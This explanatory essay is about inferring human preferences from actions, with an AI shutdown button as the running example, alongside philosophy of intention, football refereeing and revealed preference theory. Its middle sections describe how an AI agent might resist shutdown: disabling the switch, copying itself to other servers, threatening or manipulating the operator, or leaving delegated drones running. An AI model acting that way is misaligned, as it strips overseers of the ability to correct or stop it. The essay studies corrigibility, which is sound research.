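# Reading human actions as signals of preference: the shutdown button and the problem of interpretation

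## From a pressed button to a preference

A shutdown button lets a person turn off an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A system that respects people's wishes can also treat a press of the button as information about what somebody wants. The press is then a preference signal, an observable act from which an observer can infer how a person ranks possible outcomes. Buying a product and abandoning a film halfway through are also preference signals. The button, however, was built to communicate a single message, so one might expect that message to be easy to interpret.

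Suppose someone presses the shutdown button in a control room. It may be the operator, who has decided that the system is dangerous and wants it off for good. She may only want a ten-minute pause while she checks something, or she may be testing whether the button works. She may have slipped while reaching for her coffee, or misread the label and mistaken the button for the light switch. Someone may be threatening her, or the system may have deceived her, for example by showing a false fire alarm on her screen. It may also be her four-year-old who pressed the button. A camera over the desk would record a similar movement in most of these cases, and the button would send the same signal in all of them.

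### Four inferences

Getting from the event to a decision takes four inferences:

1. From physical event to action. The contact closed, but did a person press the button, or did something merely happen to it?
2. From action to intention. If a person pressed it, what was she trying to do?
3. From intention to preference. If she was trying to stop the system, which outcome does she rank above which?
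4. From preference to response. Given what she prefers, what should the system do?

Any one of them can go wrong while the rest are in order. Take the slip. The operator's elbow lands on the button and the system concludes that she pressed it. Everything else the system assumes may be correct: operators who press this button do mean to stop the machine, they do prefer it stopped, and stopping is then the right response. But there was no such press. An intentional action is something a person does on purpose, under at least one description of it, and the elbow's landing fits no description under which she did it on purpose. (Philosophers disagree about the exact criteria.)

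The operator who misreads the label acts intentionally, and the error comes in inferring her intention from her action. She meant to turn on the lights. "Shutting down the system" is also a true description of what she did, but her action was not intentional under that description. The same error can arise with the child and the test. The child intends to make the button click. The tester intends to find out whether the signal arrives, and whether she also intends the system to shut down depends on the kind of test.

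The threatened operator does intend to shut the system down, and an observer can correctly infer that intention from her action. But her action doesn't show what she would choose if nobody were threatening her, only that she prefers "system off, nobody hurt" to "system on, somebody hurt". Similarly, the operator in the false alarm acts on a mistaken belief. She prefers a stopped system to a fire, but there is no fire. Even an ordinary press may show only that the operator prefers "off now" to "on now", not what she wants tomorrow, so a wish for a pause and a wish for a permanent end can look alike.

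Finally, a system can read a preference correctly and still respond wrongly. *Stop button*, a 2021 forum post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, proposes a rule for scoring an AI's conduct around such a button and tests it on imagined cases. In one, people press the button and the AI stops, but the drones it has already sent out carry on and kill everyone. The rule gives this outcome a perfect score, and tailcalled concedes that the proposal's main flaw is its failure to cover delegated work. The post also leaves open whose wish the system should act on. Letting the system run only when nobody wants it stopped would require the consent of all humanity, which tailcalled calls unrealistic. The decision could instead rest with the people nearby, but there may not be any. The same question arises when a bright child in the control room understands exactly what the button does and sincerely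 wants the system off.

A system that allows for slips and false alarms can also make the opposite error, mistaking a real command for one of them and continuing to run. One reader of *Stop button* remarked that an AI has to generalise from human behaviour in training to human behaviour in the world, and that nobody wants it to shut down too rarely or too often.

### A kick and a purchase

Two everyday acts help to separate the difficulties. The first is a kick in a soccer match that sends the ball over the goalkeeper and into the net. The player may have been shooting, she may have mishit a cross to a teammate, or the ball may have struck her shin while she was looking elsewhere. The ball's flight is compatible with all three, so an observer who wants to know what she was doing has to look at her run-up, her eyes and her teammates' positions. Once the observer knows she was shooting, there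 is little left to learn about what she wanted, because a player who shoots wants her team to win, unless the match is fixed. The main difficulty is therefore inferring her intention from her movement, as it is with the slip at the control desk.

A purchase usually leaves no doubt that the buyer meant to acquire the thing, but her preferences are harder to infer. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, retells an example from a book by Tom Slee about a woman shopping for a used car. Some of the cars are good ("peaches") and some are bad ("lemons"). A peach is worth $4,000 more to her than a lemon, but she cannot tell them apart, so she cannot sensibly offer the price of a peach for what may be a lemon. No owner of a peach will accept less, so she can only expect to get a lemon. She works this out before she leaves home and sets out to buy one anyway. An observer who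 concluded that she likes lemons better than peaches would be wrong, even though she bought the lemon intentionally. Her purchase shows only that, at the price and among the options she had, she chose the lemon over the alternatives, such as going without a car.

Inferring preferences from choices, which economists call revealed preference, can fail because of the market, as it does for the car buyer, or because of the chooser. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host infers that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, and goes home wishing they had eaten less. The guest didn't lack information or options. They wanted the chips while eating them and regretted it afterwards, but the host could see only the eating. By refilling the bowl, the host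 also created more evidence for the mistaken conclusion. An operator who presses a button in a moment of alarm and regrets it an hour later is much like the guest.

A button press shares some of the difficulties of both comparisons. Like the kick, it may be unintended, though designers can make this much less likely with a hinged cover or a switch that the operator has to turn before pressing. A cover doesn't protect against a threat or a false alarm, because those influence the operator before she lifts it.

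### What the system has to assume

An observer needs a human model to draw these inferences. A human model is an assumption about how a person's beliefs and preferences produce actions, including mistaken ones. The party host's model was that people eat what they want to eat. In AI research, the model is often mathematical, and its central part is a reward function, a score over states and actions that a learning system uses to represent what someone wants.

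Tailcalled sketches a simple human model in reply to a reader who could not see how to implement the proposal in *Stop button*. The setting is a gridworld, a toy environment in which agents move from square to square. The AI models the human as someone who acts to maximise reward but fairly often makes exploratory moves that do not serve that aim. Tailcalled notes that without this allowance, the behaviour of real people would immediately refute the model. The human's reward function gives a bonus for pressing the button if they want to stop the AI and a penalty if they do not. A press is therefore good evidence that the human wants to stop the AI, but not proof, since it might have been an exploratory move.

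The choice of human model determines which explanations for a button press the system can consider. For a more realistic version of the design, tailcalled says that the AI could regard a press as a mistake if the person had tripped and fallen onto the button or been forced to press it, but that it would not think people could mistakenly *want* to press. Such a system can account for accidents and coercion, but not for a false alarm, where the operator wants to press only because of a false belief. This simplification has a purpose, because a system that may overrule people's wishes as mistaken could use the same grounds to ignore the button.

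### The shutdown problem

So far the system has only observed a press and tried to interpret it. A capable system can also affect whether the press happens, and designing a shutdown button for such a system is a separate research problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, adopts this problem from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues and defines it as designing artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The third requirement matters because a developer who must choose between safe systems and useful ones may choose the useful ones.

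Thornley introduces the button as a way to avoid a harder task, which is building an agent that always does what people want. Such an agent would also shut down whenever they wanted it to. But human preferences are complex, no simple formula captures them, and engineers have little insight into what their training methods produce. A button seems to require much less. If it always works, people can always reach it, and the agent always obeys it, then they can turn the agent off without first solving the general problem of what people want.

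The difficulty is that an agent with goals is rarely neutral about its own button. Let *U* be the value that the agent's utility function (a numerical score over outcomes that represents its preferences) gives to carrying on, let *P* be the value it gives to being off, and let *p* be the probability of a press. The agent's expected utility is

*pP* + (1 − *p*)*U* = *U* − *p*(*U* − *P*).

If *U* is larger than *P*, expected utility falls as *p* rises, so the agent gains by making a press less likely. If *P* is larger, it gains by making a press more likely. It is indifferent only when the two are equal. The agent can have these incentives without fearing death or feeling anything. An agent can achieve most goals more easily if it is still running, and Thornley says that "wanting" here can mean no more than acting as if one wanted.

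Thornley proves results of this kind for a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. In the basic situation, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The first of three theorems links preference to behaviour, roughly as the formula above does. The second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. The third suggests that patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will make greater sacrifices. All three theorems depend on stated conditions that seem innocuous, and Thornley presents these conditions partly to show where one might look for a way to avoid the results.

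An obvious fix is to put the button into the agent's goal. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a supplement on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an agent that scores outcomes by one utility function, *U*₁ ("follow the user's instructions"), until somebody presses the button, and by another, *U*₂ ("shut down with few side effects"), afterward. The agent no longer has a reason to delete the code that makes the switch, but it now has a reason to care which function applies. If shutting down scores higher than following instructions, the agent has an incentive to frighten the user into pressing the button. Designers can rescale the two functions so that the agent expects, say, 10 points from either, but the balance lasts only until circumstances change. If a setback cuts the expected value of following instructions to 6, a press would raise the agent's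 expected score by 4 points.

In all these cases, an observer can no longer infer from the press what they could before. The operator may press the button on purpose, intend a shutdown and prefer it, all because the system arranged for her to. An unpressed button is no easier to interpret, since she may be content with the system, unaware of what it is doing, or unable to get to the desk.

### Why a wire is not enough

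If a shutdown button simply cuts the power, the machine doesn't have to interpret the press. It stops whether the operator, a child or a falling book presses the button. This is adequate for many systems. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. As far as anyone can tell, MuZero does not represent the fact that people could turn it off, and it could not resist shutdown even if it did. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want.

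The reply stops working for a system that can tamper with the button's wiring or influence the person who presses it. Thornley lists some ways a system could resist shutdown: disabling the off-switch, blocking access to the power source, copying itself to other servers, and making promises or threats. A reader of *Stop button* argued that even under tailcalled's scoring rule, an AI would benefit from disconnecting the wires, or from building a copy of itself without wires, then pressing its own button and leaving the copy to pursue the original goal. Tailcalled answered that an AI that cut the wires would lose points, because the rule rewards an actual shutdown and not just a press, but granted that the rule does nothing to prevent the copying. A system can also avoid shutdown without touching the hardware, because an operator it has persuaded that all is well won't press the button, even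 if the button works perfectly.

Designers instead want a corrigible system, one disposed to accept correction or shutdown without resisting it or manipulating the people who decide. Soares and colleagues use the term to mean more than obedience to a button. In Thornley's summary of their version, a corrigible agent also lets people modify it, repairs the button if it breaks, and keeps doing these things as it changes itself or builds other agents.

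The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement says that "preference-learning problem" would have been a better name for the shutdown problem. On this view, the button was only a concrete stand-in for a system that takes in one more yes-or-no answer about what people want and adjusts its preferences accordingly. Such a system can go wrong by removing the machinery that adjusts it, or by manipulating people (or its own sensors) into giving answers that are easy to satisfy. It can also work out in advance what it expects to learn, act on that, and ignore people waving at it to stop.

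It is disputed whether one yes-or-no answer is easier to obtain than the rest of what people want. Another reader of *Stop button* pointed out that the proposal makes progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is simpler and more reliable for an AI to learn than "the human wants X" in general, and judged this plausible but unclear. Tailcalled's December 2021 follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, gives the idea some support by comparing the button with an AI that orders food for a meetup. There are many possible orders, and what the guests say depends partly on what the AI suggests, since they might object to a dish on ethical grounds only after it has come up. The button mostly avoids this problem because tailcalled reduces it to one bit and counts any indication of a wish to stop, even if the person then changes her mind. This rule simplifies the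 system's decision but does not make the operator easier to understand, and the system would shut down as promptly for a false alarm as for a real one.

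## Telling an intentional action from a mere movement

A person's arm can go up because she raises it or because somebody else pulls it up, and a photograph of the arm would look the same in both cases. Philosophers of action have long asked what separates doing something from having it happen to you. This matters at the control desk because an observer who wants to learn from a press must first establish that the operator pressed the button rather than fell against it.

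G. E. M. Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett each gave an influential account of how to tell an intentional action from a mere movement. A soccer kick can illustrate how their accounts differ.

### One kick under four descriptions

Two forwards are closing in on a defender. She swings her leg and passes the ball back to her goalkeeper, but the goalkeeper has just moved across the goal, and the ball rolls into the net. "She moved her leg", "she passed the ball back" and "she scored an own goal" are all true descriptions of what the defender did, though she scored by accident. A spectator who has just sat down, and who thinks the defender's team is attacking that goal, says "she was shooting". That description is false, even though the ball went where a good shot would have gone, because a kick is a shot only if the player is trying to score.

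In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defined intentional actions as those "to which a certain sense of the question 'why ?' has application" (quoted in Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, *The structure of intentional action*). In this sense, the question asks for the person's reason for acting. If we ask a defender why she moved her leg, she may say she was passing the ball back, and if we ask why she passed it back, she may say the forwards were about to take it from her. But if we ask why she scored an own goal, she will reject the question, because she didn't know she was doing that. Her kick was therefore intentional under the descriptions "moving her leg" and "passing the ball back", but unintentional under "scoring an own goal". If an opponent had blasted the ball against her shin, she would reject the question under every description, and what happened would not be an action of hers at all.

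A child who presses a shutdown button just because he feels like it has pressed it intentionally. If he answers "no particular reason" when asked why, he has not rejected the question.

Anscombe's question is useful to an observer who can ask it and trust the answer. A defender bribed to lose the match would also say she meant to pass, and a threatened operator may be too afraid to explain herself.

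Davidson added in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. A reason, on this account, combines something the person wants with a belief that the action will help to get it. Suppose the defender's coach has forbidden back-passes and she would enjoy annoying him. She then has two reasons to pass back, but she may have acted on only one of them, so listing both is not enough to explain the kick.

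Causation is not enough either, as Davidson himself pointed out in *Freedom to Act* (1973). In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realises he could get rid of both by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so badly that his hand opens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson despaired of stating in general terms how a reason has to cause a movement for the movement to count as intentional.

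Suppose a gambler offers a football defender money for an own goal. She hasn't decided whether to accept, but the thought of the money makes her leg shake, and her back-pass goes into the net. The bribe caused the own goal, but she did not score it on purpose.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett begins with prediction. An observer could predict the ball's path from the force and angle of the kick. To predict what the defender will do next, it is far easier to treat her as a rational agent and ask what she believes and wants. This is the intentional stance, and an observer is entitled to take it wherever it predicts well. A spectator who assumes the defender wanted to score in that net will make bad predictions for the rest of the match. He will do better if he assumes she wanted to keep the ball and thought the goalkeeper was still at the near post.

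The intentional stance suits an observer who has only behaviour to go on, because it requires no access to the defender's nerves or private thoughts. But its support comes from many predictions, and one kick provides very little evidence. We would predict the same kick whether she wanted to keep the ball and was wrong about the goalkeeper, or wanted to lose and was right about the goalkeeper.

### A missed shot and a dead button

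We can't reliably infer what a player was trying to do from what happened to the ball. An own goal can be the unintended result of an intentional kick, and most shots at goal miss.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law to set out conditions for direct intent. A person directly intends a result of her action if she could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, believes the action can cause it, and aims at it. The action doesn't have to succeed or even be likely to succeed. Ashton borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits, he intended to hit, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. By the same reasoning, a midfielder who shoots over the bar from forty metres was trying to score. A supporter in the stands may want the goal just as much, but she cannot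 intend it without some action that she believes would affect the result.

Ashton's conditions refer to the person's own estimate, so they also cover attempts that could never have succeeded. In one of his cases, a man plants a bomb without knowing that the police sold him a dud, and he still intends the explosion. Similarly, if an operator presses the shutdown button without knowing that someone has cut the wire, the press does nothing, but it is just as good a sign of what she was trying to do as a press that works. A system that treated only effective presses as evidence would ignore useful information.

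The weakest of these conditions is the last, the aim. Ashton lets an observer infer the aim if the person had other options she thought less likely to produce the result. This is too generous, as the defender's case shows. She knew that a back-pass carries a small risk of an own goal, and she could have kicked the ball into the stands with almost no risk, so on a literal reading she intended the own goal. Ashton defends the clause on the grounds that courts, which can't look inside the accused's head either, do the same, though he advises care in applying it. The defender differs from a player who wants to lose because she would have made the same pass even if an own goal had been impossible.

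### Why a penalty to the left shows no liking for the left

There is hardly any doubt that a player taking a penalty kick intends to score, since the ball lies still, 11 metres from the goal, with only the goalkeeper in the way. The kicker also chooses a side on purpose, so the choice may seem to show which side the kicker prefers.

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches played between September 1995 and June 2000, more than 90% of them in the Italian, Spanish and English leagues. Kickers scored from 80.1% of them. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal line, which is less time than a goalkeeper needs to react and get across, so the two players have to choose at the same moment. The kicker's chances depend on both choices (left and right are from the goalkeeper's point of view):

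| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 55.2% scored | 94.2% scored |
| Kick to the right | 96.4% scored | 71.1% scored |

A kicker who always shot to the right would soon meet goalkeepers who always dived right, and would score about 71% of the time instead of 80%. The kicker therefore has to be unpredictable. Let *g* be the probability that the goalkeeper dives left. Ignoring the rare kicks and dives to the centre, the chance of scoring is

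left: 0.552*g* + 0.942(1 − *g*)

right: 0.964*g* + 0.711(1 − *g*).

The two are equal when *g* is about 0.36. The kicker then scores about 80% of the time with either, and so has no reason to rank one side above the other. If goalkeepers dived left less than about 36% of the time, kickers should always shoot left, and if they dived left more often, kickers should always shoot right. Game theorists call this balance a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by favouring a side.

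Even a long record of a player's penalties would not show that the player prefers one side. By the same calculation, the kicker should shoot left about 39% of the time, because at that rate goalkeepers gain no advantage by guessing. The rate follows from how often each combination of kick and dive produces a goal, and it also varies with the kicker's foot. In Palacios-Huerta's data, right-footed players sent 54% of their kicks to the goalkeeper's right and left-footed players 40%, presumably because most players strike the ball better in one direction.

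Palacios-Huerta reports evidence that real players behave this way. Individual players' success rates were statistically identical across their choices, and their choices were independent from one kick to the next. When all the players are pooled, kicks to the left went in about 76% of the time and kicks to the right about 82%. The theory's prediction applies to each player, not to a mixture of players with different strengths, so this gap does not refute it, but the support for the theory comes from the player-by-player tests.

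Other samples are harder to interpret. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, usually had five or fewer penalties per player, so they could test predictions only about players in aggregate. *Decision making on the spot*, from City, University of London, gives success rates of 76.7% on the left, 70.1% on the right and 81.0% in the centre from a 2002 paper on 459 French and Italian penalties, apparently the same sample. Sentana Lledo (2015), in *The Behaviour of Players in Games with a Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, found equal success rates when he distinguished only left from right, but not when he divided the players' options more finely. The result thus depends on how the researcher describes the action, much as it does with the defender's own goal.

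A penalty kicker who shoots to the left wants a goal and picks that side to surprise the goalkeeper, not because they like the left. An operator might likewise choose the time of a shutdown test so that the system can't prepare for it. If she pressed the button at ten past three, the press would be fully intentional, but it wouldn't show how she feels about that time.

### How referees decide

Football also has a procedure for telling an action from an accident, which officials must apply within seconds. An attacker in an offside position may not profit from a ball that bounces to her off a defender, but there is no offence if the defender deliberately plays the ball to her. The referee must therefore decide whether the defender deliberately played the ball or was merely hit by it.

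The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, clarified its guidance on this in July 2022. Law 5 - The Ref's *A Law 11 Revolution* (2022), a post on a refereeing blog, traces the change to irritation within UEFA, European football's governing body, over the Nations League final between Spain and France and over a Belgian goal against Russia at Euro 2020. According to IFAB's *Law 11* (2022), a player deliberately plays the ball when she has control of it and could pass it, gain possession of it or clear it. The guidance gives referees these signs of control:

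- The player could see the ball clearly as it came towards her from some way off.
- The ball wasn't going fast.
- Its direction was not unexpected.
- The player had time to coordinate her movement, and wasn't just stretching or jumping by instinct or making only slight contact.
- The ball was on the ground, where it is easier to play than in the air.

All five signs are visible to a referee or on camera, and they concern the player's opportunity to act on purpose, not what she wanted. Under the guidance, a play can be deliberate even if it is inaccurate or unsuccessful, so a pass that goes straight to an opponent still counts. In Anscombe's terms, the player intentionally played the ball but did not intentionally give it away.

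The guidance leaves much to the referee's judgment. It sets no minimum distance or maximum speed and gives no rule for weighing the signs when they conflict, as when a slow ball comes through a crowd of legs. Referees are to use the signs "as appropriate". IFAB's *Circular no. 26* also directs match officials to video clips, so they learn partly from examples. The Premier League's *Offside Delaying the flag / Deliberate play / Interference* adds considerations for recognising an "uncontrolled action", the first being that the ball travelled only a short distance.

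The category is also narrower than intentional action. A defender who throws herself at a fast pass and gets a toe to it acts on purpose, but she may not have had control, and the referee can then treat the touch as a deflection. A deliberate save, which IFAB defines as stopping, or trying to stop, a ball that is going into or very close to the goal, doesn't put the attacker onside either. The guidance is better understood as a way of deciding when a defender's touch should cancel an offside than as a theory of intention.

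The method also works well at the control desk. An observer can check whether the operator could see the button, whether she had time to move deliberately, and whether anything jolted her arm. A hinged cover makes these signs more informative, because lifting it takes time and coordination. The signs help tell a deliberate press from a stumble, but they do little to distinguish an operator who wants the system off from one who thinks she is turning on the lights, since both have a clear view and plenty of time.

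### What would she have done otherwise?

Computer scientists have tried to define agency and intention using counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if one variable were different and the rest of the causal model stayed the same. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't change its shape to fit a wider pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

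The main illustration is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it sets off to the left. A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right, but it lands on the left a quarter of the time, so seeing where it lands once reveals little about what it was trying to do. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse starts going left once it learns this, the change shows that its earlier movements were aimed at getting the cheese.

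In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to particular outcomes. Roughly, a person acts in order to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for her, were it guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

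Formally, let *a* be the action the person chose and *b* an alternative. She intended outcome *o* if

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b*, with *o* fixed as it would be under *a*,

and if fixing anything less than *o* would not be enough. The second condition keeps side effects out.

To apply the test to a button press, suppose the operator values having the system off at 10, having it on at 0, and doing the paperwork that a press requires at −1.

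1. As things stand, pressing gives her 10 − 1 = 9 and not pressing gives her 0. She presses.
2. Now suppose that the system is certain to stop whatever she does. Not pressing gives her 10, and pressing still gives her 9. She has no reason left to press, so she pressed in order to stop the system.
3. Go back to the start and suppose instead that the button's click is certain to sound whatever she does. Not pressing still gives her 0, because the system stays on. She presses as before, so the click was a side effect.

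The next table shows the same test applied to other people from the control room, assuming each knows about the guarantee in advance.

| | No guarantee | System will stop anyway | Lights will come on anyway | Click will sound anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who wants the system off | press | no press | press | press |
| Operator who takes the button for a light switch | press | press | no press | press |
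| Child who likes the click | press | press | press | no press |
| Operator whose elbow slips | press | press | press | press |

The light-switch case works because the calculation uses the operator's own causal model. Ward and colleagues prove that a person can intentionally cause only those outcomes that her action causes according to her own model, and in this operator's model nothing connects the button to the system. The last row is the counterpart of the rock in the pipe, since the elbow would have landed on the button whatever the operator believed or wanted.

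An operator who presses the button under threat would produce the same row as the operator who wants the system off. This is the right result, because she does intend to stop the system, as a means of keeping somebody from harm. To find out that stopping it is only a means, an observer would need another column, in which the person threatening her is certain to do nothing even if the system keeps running. She wouldn't press then either, but an operator who thinks the system itself is dangerous still would.

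If the operator has two reasons for pressing the button, each strong enough alone, she will still press it when either one is removed, so an observer who changes one thing at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Ward and colleagues address this by guaranteeing several outcomes at once and looking for the smallest set that changes her choice. The number of combinations grows rapidly, and the researchers acknowledge that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

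The climber is a harder case. If the other man's weight were certain to disappear anyway, the climber would not think of letting go, so he would keep his nerve and his grip. His grip thus responds to the guarantee just as a deliberate choice would. The formal definition avoids counting the loosening as intentional only if the modeller has already decided that it was not a choice, which is what the observer wanted to find out. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. They explain it by the man's ignorance of who the pedestrian was. This explanation works for their version, but not for one in which he recognises his uncle and loses control for that reason.

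A more varied set of changes would help, because a deliberate action adapts to whatever means will work. If the ice were so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, a mouse that wanted the cheese on the right would set off to the left. A climber trying to get rid of the weight would grip harder if that were the way to do it, but a frightened climber's hand would still open. Testing for this takes even more trials.

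### Why one press is not enough

Someone who watches a single press sees only the "No guarantee" column of the table, where all four rows are the same. The rows differ only in the other columns, which describe presses that did not take place.

With software, an experimenter can test what the agent would have done in other situations. Ward and colleagues discuss programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right end of the level. One program ran to the end and got the coin every time. When researchers put a coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it had not been running in order to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, changed course. An onlooker who saw only ordinary levels could not have told which program was trying to get the coin.

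This is much harder to do with an operator, because she has to know about a change before it can affect her decision. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about the mouse, which can adapt only to changes that last for many runs, giving it time to learn about them. An engineer who secretly disconnects the button to see whether the operator still presses it will learn nothing about her aim, because she believes the button works and would press it either way.

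We can simply tell a person that an outcome is guaranteed, but doing so may also affect their behaviour in other ways. Ward and colleagues met this problem when they tried their test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. It translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A message telling the operator that the system will shut itself down at noon has the same defect. She may not press the button because the shutdown she wants will happen anyway, or because she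 infers that someone more senior is dealing with the problem.

If the observer is the system that the button controls, it faces two further obstacles. A successful press switches the system off, so there may be no second press to compare with the first. And if the system altered the operator's circumstances to see when she would press, it would be influencing the use of its own shutdown button, which is part of what designers of such buttons are trying to prevent.

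Training raises a different problem. Suppose the operator has drilled so often that she automatically presses the button whenever the alarm sounds, even when she knows the system is about to stop anyway. Her press no longer depends on whether it is needed to stop the system, so by the counterfactual test she isn't pressing in order to stop it. Kenton and colleagues consider the similar case of a thermostat connected to a heater that somebody has converted to cool the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. The purpose of the operator's press may likewise lie in the training programme, in which case an observer would have to study the drill to find it.

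Pandžić and colleagues try to measure intention from the record of what an agent does and what happens around it, without using hypothetical cases. They propose five measures, based on features that neuroscientists associate with intentional action, and treat intention as a matter of degree. One is the conditional entropy *H*(*A* | *E*), which is how uncertain the agent's next action *A* remains once the observer knows the surrounding events *E*. High uncertainty suggests that the agent had real alternatives and was not just reacting to a stimulus. Another is how much the agent's past actions help predict its next one, as a stand-in for memory of a plan. They stress that no single measure is sufficient, since someone who throws a die to choose an action is also hard to predict.

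These measures need a long record from a stable environment, but emergency presses are rare. Even with such a record, an operator who presses the button whenever there is a fire and never otherwise would have a conditional entropy of zero, the same as a pure reflex, even if she weighed the decision carefully every time.

For a single press, then, the observer has to rely on indirect evidence. They can ask the operator why she did it, and check whether she had enough time and could see well enough to do it on purpose. For the columns they never saw, they need a human model to estimate what someone in her position would have done. An observer who assumes that trained operators never misread a label will put the light-switch press in the wrong row, no matter how good the recording of her hand is.

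## What a purchase shows about the buyer's preferences

People rarely buy fruit by accident, so an observer who sees a shopper pay for four apples and three pears can assume she meant to buy them and infer her preferences from the purchase. Economists have studied this inference since the 1930s. They usually model a buyer as choosing what she likes best from what she can afford.

In 1938, economists explained purchases by the buyer's utility, which most of them thought nobody could measure. That year the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, and defining preference by choice instead. An economist would then need to know only prices and purchases, not what the buyer was thinking.

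### Two baskets of fruit

When a buyer takes one basket although she could have afforded another, economists say that she has revealed a preference for the one she took. Let *p* be the list of prices, *x* the basket she buys and *y* some other basket, and write *p·x* for the cost of *x* at those prices. She reveals *x* preferred to *y* if

*p·x* ≥ *p·y*.

If *y* was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because she could have bought *y* and spent the change on more fruit. This assumes that she always prefers more fruit to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that the theory needs some such assumption. Without one, a buyer could be indifferent between all baskets and might buy anything, so no record of purchases could count against the theory.

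Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out reversals. If she buys *x* at prices *p*, and a different basket *y* at prices *q*, then

*p·x* ≥ *p·y* implies *q·x* > *q·y*.

If the buyer bought *x* when she could afford *y*, she may buy *y* on another day only if she cannot then afford *x*.

Suppose she goes to the market twice, and spends 10 on Monday and 14 on Friday.

| | Cost of 4 apples and 3 pears | Cost of 6 apples and 2 pears |
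|---|---|---|
| Monday (apples 1, pears 2) | 10, bought | 10 |
| Friday (apples 2, pears 1) | 11 | 14, bought |

On Monday she could afford either basket and took the one with 4 apples and 3 pears. On Friday she could again afford either but took 6 apples and 2 pears, so her two choices violate the axiom. She bought more apples after their price had doubled, and fewer pears after theirs had halved. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases. The 14 she spent on Friday would also have bought 5 apples and 4 pears, one more of each than in Monday's basket. Friday's choice therefore implies that she strictly prefers Friday's basket to Monday's, but Monday's choice implies that she likes Monday's basket at least as much.

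Now suppose that Friday's basket was a gift for a neighbour who loves apples. Monday's purchase shows what the shopper likes, and Friday's shows what she thinks her neighbour likes. The observer's new interpretation removes the contradiction, even though the prices and quantities are the same.

An observer can remove any violation by dividing the goods more finely, into "apples for me" and "apples for the neighbour", or into "apples on Monday" and "apples on Friday". But if every purchase involves a new kind of good, the axiom no longer forbids anything. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses an example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which someone drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next day to stay calm for an important meeting. Her choices are consistent if we count "tea before an important meeting" as a separate option. But we have to know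 why she chose the tea to know that this description is right.

In 1973 the economist Sydney Afriat introduced an efficiency index to measure how bad a violation is, based on how far a buyer's budgets must shrink before the contradictions go away. A score of 1 means that no shrinking is necessary. The fruit buyer scores 1 even though she violates the axiom. Her two baskets cost exactly the same on Monday, so any cut to Monday's budget, however small, puts the basket of 6 and 2 out of reach, and the score is the limit as that cut goes to zero. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns of this defect in the index when two costs are exactly equal. The equal costs also make the example fragile, since an observer who recorded one of Monday's prices slightly wrong might have seen no violation.

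### From receipts to a utility function

The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time. With three or more goods, a buyer can satisfy it and still reveal *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of any length. Economists now mostly use a version called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids any chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

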